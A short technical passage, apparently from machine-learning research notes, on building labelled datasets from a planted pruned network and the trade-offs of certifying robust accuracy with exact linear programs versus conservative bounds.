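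The labels would still be artificial, since they would include the pruned network's mistakes. Proving robustness would also be difficult, because the exact method may need more than $10^{18}$ linear programs once 60 neurons can switch. A faster method can use a conservative bound, which proves that some inputs are safe but leaves others undecided. Awasthi and colleagues give an efficient test of this kind for quadratics. Discarding the undecided images would keep the guarantee of 100% robust accuracy, but the remaining images would tend to lie far from the planted network's decision boundary. Student networks might then succeed on these images even if training fails on the harder ones that separate small networks from large ones.
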